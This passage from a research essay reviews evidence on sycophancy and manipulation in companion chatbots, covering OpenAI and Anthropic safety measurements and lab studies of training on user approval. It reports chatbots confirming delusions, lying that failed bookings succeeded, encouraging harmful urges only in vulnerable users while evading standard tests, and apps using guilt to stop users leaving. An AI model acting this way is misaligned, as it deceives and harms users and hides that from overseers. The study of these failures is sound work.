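The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own systems did, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o and OpenAI's systems compared it with the original GPT-5. OpenAI had already reported that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so the October version's lead over GPT-4o should have been larger than its lead over the original GPT-5. This may be partly because the clinicians judged only difficult conversations. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which tends to make a real difference look smaller.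 But OpenAI used the same written definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to track its performance, which biases the automated scores upward, so the clinicians' figures are the safer guide to how much the model improved.

Some outside evidence supports the direction of the change. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford and found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. They also found that GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

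### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI had admitted this weakness in August 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a dangerous answer many messages later.

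Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards didn't weaken at all. If a model answers each dangerous message safely 99% of the time, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that it answers 100 such messages safely is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Any weakening adds to this. The problem matters most for companion products, where a conversation may continue for weeks, and it limits what a company can learn from single-question tests.

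In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases where the user might harm somebody else. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the later test must have been harder or otherwise different. The percentages show progress within each test, but they can't be combined to track how safe long conversations have become.

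The May update also dealt with danger signs spread over several conversations. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. With these notes, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who is in no danger.

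OpenAI now also lets adults name a Trusted Contact, someone ChatGPT can help them reach in a crisis. This carries out a proposal from August 2025 to involve other people.

### Anthropic's studies of harm in conversations

OpenAI's estimates describe the state of the user. Anthropic has also measured how its own chatbot may make things worse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which people might give up their own judgment:

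- Claude may distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user may leave moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user may leave personal decisions and actions to Claude, for example by sending the messages it writes to a lover word for word.

The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

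Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. This kind of harm is therefore most likely in the emotional conversations that companion products attract.

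In the worst cases, Claude answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further beliefs on each reply. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that wasn't really their own, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

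Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Classifier errors could also make the figures too high or too low. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a rating of "severe" as correct even when the human chose "moderate". The comparison between topics is more reliable than any single percentage.

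The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Users who still hold a false belief don't know to give a thumbs-down for it, so a company that relies on these ratings can mistake unnoticed harm for success.

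The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have gotten worse, people may have come to trust it with more personal problems, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

Researchers tested whether Anthropic's training would correct models' habit of taking over the user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among them. The chosen replies were neither much better nor much worse in this respect than the average reply. The reward model didn't favour such behaviour, as users appeared to, but training with it wouldn't have removed the habit either.

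A later Anthropic study went on to change the model. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for roughly a third of all the sycophantic ones:

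0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.33.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. They might reject Claude's first assessment or add many details that favoured their own side.

Anthropic created invented conversations with these patterns and trained new models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the replies. It then tested the models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. The new model read the earlier replies as its own, which made it harder for it to respond differently because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

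Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the models. Claude also graded both the training and the study, so any flattery that Claude fails to recognise could remain after training and go undetected in the study. Even so, this is a clear example of the process that the testing-ground idea describes, and Anthropic did it without training on users' approval.

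### Turning conversations into tests

OpenAI has developed two kinds of test from real conversations. One uses conversations in which its existing models gave poor replies. OpenAI runs a new model on them and has another model grade whether each reply breaks the company's rules. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says it introduced this test because models were scoring too high on its older tests to show further progress. Error rates on the test are much higher than in ordinary use.

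Choosing test cases where an old model failed can make any new model look better. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of prompts, and a company runs it on 10,000 prompts and keeps the 1,000 failures as a test. The same model, run again, will fail on only about 100 of them, an apparent improvement of 90% although nothing has changed. A fair comparison has to rerun the old model on the chosen cases alongside the new one.

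Newer models don't always score better on hard cases. On prompts about self-harm, GPT-5.4 gave acceptable replies 98.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 95.9%, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card. The newer model therefore failed about three times as often, though OpenAI says most of the declines across its categories were not statistically significant. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, also saw no improvement in mental health or emotional reliance, and pointed out that the tests measure only whether a reply broke the rules, which means a cold, useless reply to someone in despair could pass.

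OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant with simulated users who keep talking and try to draw the model into bad behaviour, which better matches a long companion conversation. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests from real use more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second kind of test is meant to predict how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model. Researchers pick recent conversations at random and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

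OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 and a result of 15 give an error of 1.5. The median error across several GPT-5 models was also 1.5. For categories that both methods could test, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of large changes 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the hard cases.

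Those 13 comparisons did not include mental health or emotional reliance. The table shows the method's results for the three categories closest to companion use, in failures per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 here means the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers.

| | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
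| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been more accurate than the forecast. The actual rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast and two and a half times GPT-5.2's rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found no support for the hope that its forecasts would beat the assumption of no change across all 20 categories.

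The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and expect to reduce those differences. Emotional reliance may also be hard to forecast from single replies. The simulation shows how a new model would continue a conversation shaped by an older one, but not how a user's attachment would grow if the new model had been there from the start. In early experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, though they didn't report results for emotional conversations separately.

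Errors of this size matter when a company decides whether to release a model. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 emotional-reliance failures per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have exceeded it in real use despite a forecast below it. The researchers finalized the revised forecasts in the table after the release but before they looked at the results, so they did not guide the decision to release the model. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the error, since without the paper nobody outside the company would have known that the rate had more than doubled.

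The method can't measure faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious faults may be that rare. It also excludes users who have opted out of training, as well as temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most private conversations.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own conversations, but independent researchers would still need access to conversations. OpenAI tried the public WildChat collection as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 63.9% of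 the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before the flattering GPT-4o update and many of the attachments to GPT-4o that users later mourned.

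## Experiments on models: what training for approval teaches

OpenAI changed several things at once in the April 2025 update, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Researchers can isolate the cause by training one copy of a model on approval and comparing it with another copy. They mostly use small open models and simulated users, because training a chatbot to exploit real people would be expensive and unethical.

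### Choosing the most pleasing reply

Suppose a company scores each reply by the formula

score = true value + bonus for pleasing the user.

Ninety per cent of the chatbot's replies are frank, with a true value of 5 and no bonus. The other 10% are flattering, with a true value of 3 and a bonus of 3, so they score 6. The company generates N replies to each message and shows the user the one with the highest score. The user sees flattery whenever at least one of the N replies is flattering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

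| Replies to choose from | Chance of flattery | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.10 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 34% | 5.34 | 4.31 |
| 16 | 81% | 5.81 | 3.37 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 6.00 | 3.00 |

A company that tracked only the score would see it rise steadily while its replies got worse. If the bonus were 1.5, however, a flattering reply would score 4.5 and win only when all N replies were flattering, which would happen once in 10,000 messages when N is four. Stronger selection thus strengthens whatever preference is built into the score, good or bad.

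Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for choosing the best of N replies and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. In the second case, the probability of reply y after training is proportional to

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is its probability before training, r(y) its score and β the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. In the example above, flattery rises from 10% to 23% of replies if β is 1, and to 94% if β is 0.2. Flattery can also increase when flattering replies score lower on average, provided that a few of them score extremely high and the penalty is weak.

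The researchers then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief from the user, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, agreement with the false belief rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. So although these reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, optimising against them would still make the model worse on a large minority.

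### How much people favour agreement

Reward models learn from people's choices, and people's preference for agreement is weak on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of such choices and calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic collection labelled by crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors compare models), and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right.

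The collections differed much more on mistaken claims about morality and relationships, which come up often in companion conversations. The preference for agreement with these claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users choosing between answers to their own questions, so they are the most similar of the three groups to chatbot app users. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who judge replies to their own prompts would favour agreement more, partly because they share the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the collections also differ in their models, topics and instructions to raters.

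### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest demonstration of where such training can lead. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that needs only replies labelled good or bad.

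Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy setting, users described an urge towards violence, theft or drug use and rewarded support for it, so the chatbot learned to encourage such urges. In a booking setting, the tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree strongly with extreme political opinions. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

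In these first tests every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most therapy users reward good advice and only a small minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage it in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the chatbot earned the highest reward by telling the two groups apart. It did this using background descriptions, which presented the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

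Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even when all users had rewarded harm. When only 2% of the therapy users had done so, the scores matched the original model's. A test that never presents a vulnerable user can't trigger behaviour that the model shows only to vulnerable users. Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check, because when the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

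### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for attention rather than private conversation. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages at a time, and the models learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

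After this second kind of training, the audience preferred the trained model's messages to the original model's in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. The table shows how often another AI model, GPT-4o, found harmful content in the messages.

| Content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
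| Populism in election messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, but most of the increases were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was an increase from about 17 to about 49 of 1,024 posts. Some of these posts contained fairly minor errors, such as a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78. After training, Llama's posts won more contests but contained less disinformation.

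The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was by combining results from different training methods and models. For sales, it pairs a 6.3-point gain from one training method with a 14% rise in misrepresentation from the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Deception also didn't always help the models win. After training with the simpler method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often in its sales pitches, but its win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points.

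El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The figure in the simulation was 55.9%, so simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in this case.

### Training for warmth

Meta's assistant became more cheerful when the company trained it on heart reactions, and people want warmth from a companion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o.

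The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average in tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models kept most of their general ability and refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company could therefore run ordinary tests of ability and safety on a warm companion and miss the problem.

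The team also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, which suggests that warmth, rather than extra training itself, caused the damage. Using a system prompt to tell models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with the replies unchanged and once with warm rewrites. Llama's score on a mathematics test fell from 39% to 25% with unchanged replies but was 41% with warm ones. DeepSeek's fell from 82% to 55% with unchanged replies and to 59% with warm ones. In these cases, the conversations themselves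 lowered scores more than the warm style did.

Model size may explain why the two studies differ. Small models easily lose other abilities when trained on new material, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their smallest model lost general knowledge. Their cold-style comparison is good evidence that warmth itself reduced accuracy in the larger models, which Shi and colleagues didn't train.

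Shi and colleagues also trained models to match their tone to the situation by being direct about mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional about medicine and warm when someone needed support. In all six comparisons, these models scored higher than uniformly warm models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. But even in the most successful case, Llama gave non-sycophantic answers only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, and its score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32%.

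In the same study, when the researchers added feelings such as sadness or desperation to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent people to crisis services instead of answering their questions. A companion chatbot trained only to avoid flattery could still fail upset users in this way.

### Adding safety data and filtering bad examples

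Williams and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy, which is to keep teaching the model to be safe while it learns from users. They mixed two public safety datasets into each round, in amounts up to 75% of the training data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. The model improved on standard safety tests while still encouraging vulnerable therapy users. The remedy could therefore make a company more confident in a model that was still dangerous. The safety data probably contained few situations like those where the model had learned to manipulate people.

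The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before training. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model learned bad behaviour from borderline cases that passed. In the booking setting, the filter made the manipulation harder to notice, because the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began discouraging people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

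### Limiting the influence of approval

A company can instead give approval less weight. In the worked example, let w be the weight on the bonus. The flattering reply wins if

3 + 3w > 5,

which is true when w is above about 0.67. A cap of 0.5 would therefore make the frank reply win, however many replies the company generated. But a user who badly wants reassurance might give flattery a bonus of 6 instead of 3, and then the flattering reply wins whenever w is above 0.33. A cap that works for the average user can fail for the people most likely to become dependent.

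In Meta's experiment with hearts, even the smaller weight had side effects. For its companion characters, Meta relied mainly on paid annotators instead. But Nie and colleagues report that predictions of users' approval correlated highly with scores from the reward model based on the annotators' choices, so replacing users with annotators may remove less of the bias than it seems to.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty from a reply's score when it agrees with a false belief. In the example, a one-point penalty would make both kinds of reply score 5, so training would leave flattery at 10% of replies. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising also changes the rest of the model's behaviour the least. They haven't trained a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of misplaced agreement. The model could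 learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Users often rate a reply before they know whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if the rating comes later. The researchers' chatbots, built on small Llama models, advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers measured the customer's true benefit by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

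When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, training made them more satisfied, but their true benefit fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. In hindsight simulation, the alternative method, a language model first predicted what would happen after the purchase, and the customer rated the conversation with that knowledge. Satisfaction and true benefit then both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A study with human participants also favoured the hindsight method.

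The method works because the chatbot can persuade a customer to expect an 8K television but can't change which television arrives. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. Training on the shopping task also affected truthfulness on a general test, which fell for models trained on immediate ratings and rose for those trained with hindsight.

This remedy is the most encouraging, but it would be much harder to use for companionship. Whether a television has the right resolution is a simple fact, but a simulator for a companion product would have to predict whether months of conversation will leave someone less lonely or more isolated. Nobody has shown that a language model can make that prediction well. A company could get part of the benefit without simulation by asking users a week later whether a conversation had helped.

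### Training against a grader

Companies can also replace users' approval with a model that grades replies against written rules, but those rules can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

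The researchers then trained copies of a very small Llama model on rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. When trained to show the values, the models agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained to suppress them and 37.9% under neutral rules. The gap between the opposing rules grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had chosen these values because they were the most likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. Training on a badly written rule can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but most rules about kindness may do little harm.

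A better grader checks whether the user is right before judging the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one that agreed with human judgments on about 92% of 398 examples, though they used it only for measurement, not for training. *FIGS* (2026) addresses the opposite mistake, treating all warmth as flattery. It uses pairs of replies that share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but only one reaches a justified conclusion. It also gives examples of warm replies that an existing test flags as sycophantic but the researchers' own AI judge clears. Training a companion to pass the existing test could make it cold without making it more honest.

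Graders can also miss what only the user knows. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised replies with and without seeing the user's feedback. The replies revised without it fixed the user's problem less often, but an AI judge still preferred them in most settings. A company that ignored user feedback entirely would lose useful information as well as flattery.

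Anthropic's work on personal guidance, which used a copy of Claude as the grader, is the closest thing to a success in a released product. Claude became less sycophantic, but Anthropic couldn't attribute the change to this training alone. The laboratory studies make the training a more plausible explanation, because they show that the source of the reward affects how sycophantic a model becomes.

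### From simulated users to real products

Simulated users are the weakest part of much of this evidence. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared what language models treat as engaging with how people respond online. Models asked to write more engaging answers added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but real engagement was more closely associated with emotion and expressiveness. Simulated users may therefore reward emotional replies less than real people do. In contrast, the simulated vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues probably reward harmful replies more than real people would, because the researchers designed them to do so consistently and real people are more varied.

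Most of the trained models were also far weaker than current frontier models, and susceptibility varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short description of the user before a question, as a chatbot with memory might receive. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Even models that a company has not trained on approval can thus become more sycophantic when given information about the user, which companion products usually have.

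Some of the laboratory results closely match what companies have seen. Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions and the GPT-4o update both became worse in ways that users' immediate reactions had rewarded. The gap between immediate and later satisfaction in the shopping experiment resembles users' ratings of Claude, which were high when users had adopted a false belief and low when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably across all subjects. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply.

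In the most alarming laboratory result, a model treated most people well but manipulated a vulnerable few. The accounts from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic include no confirmed case of this, though their averages would probably not reveal one. A company could test for it by sending a model the same message many times, describing the user as lonely or dependent on the chatbot in some versions but not others, and checking whether the advice changes.

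## Experiments on people: whether users reward behaviour that harms them

Experiments with simulated users can show what a chatbot learns when users reward flattery, but not whether real people would reward it. The answer for real people depends on what the experiment measures. Someone may rate a reply highly and come back the next day, yet be no happier a month later. A company can see the rating and the return visit in its logs, but it has to ask users whether they are happier.

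### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with somebody and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice.

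Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined dilemmas and gave similar results. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment.

The comparison chatbot actively disapproved of people's actions, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them stubborn. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so people who felt more in the right weren't always mistaken.

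*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the experiment measured first impressions.

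Preferences also vary between people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found many complaints about ChatGPT's flattery. But some people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted an affirming chatbot and said it helped them. Other users worried that these people were the most likely to become dependent.

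Sharma and colleagues found that in the Claude conversations most likely to distort someone's view of reality, users usually sought confirmation and the problem tended to grow as the conversation went on.

### When users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations on six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said it was leaving, and two people classified the app's reply.

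Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, is designed for wellbeing and produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

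These rates don't show how often real users encounter such replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character's creator may have meant it to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from training, came from developers' instructions or arose by accident.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how much they wanted to stop using it. The table combines the results of both experiments. An asterisk means the wish to stop was clearly higher than after the neutral reply.

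| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| The chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8* |
| The chatbot demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2* |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| The chatbot begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0* |

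All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The largest gain was about three messages and 82 seconds. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so high because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no further messages.

Curiosity and anger both kept people talking. When the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say, people stayed to find out. Anger led people to write more messages and more words without staying much longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off. About 75% of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Participants rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended, so some may have decided they were curious because they had stayed.

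Enjoyment doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. The hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues warn in their summary that the tactics that extend use also make people want to leave the product. Three tactics had this effect, but the curiosity hook, which kept people longest, did not. The neutral reply in the second experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have hidden a small increase in the wish to leave caused by the hook. The researchers also measured intentions about an imaginary app, not actual departures. If the result holds in real products, a company that chose replies by their effect on time spent and customers lost would drop the begging and threats but keep the hook, unless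 the law forbade it.

### Effects over several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The team asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It assigned each person one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

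People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. On average, loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

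The randomised comparisons don't suggest that a more engaging chatbot is always worse for people. People given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. At equal usage, they were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal topics left people lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topics. These differences in loneliness and dependence were all small. Comparing people with equal usage also undoes some of the randomisation, because the voice affected how long they talked.

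The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a companion chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants received $100 for completing the trial and averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the team had asked for. Most had never used a companion chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested more directly what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship. They identified a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity, v, associated with humour, displays of emotion and interest in the user. They then added or subtracted some of this pattern while the model was writing:

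h′ = h + λv,

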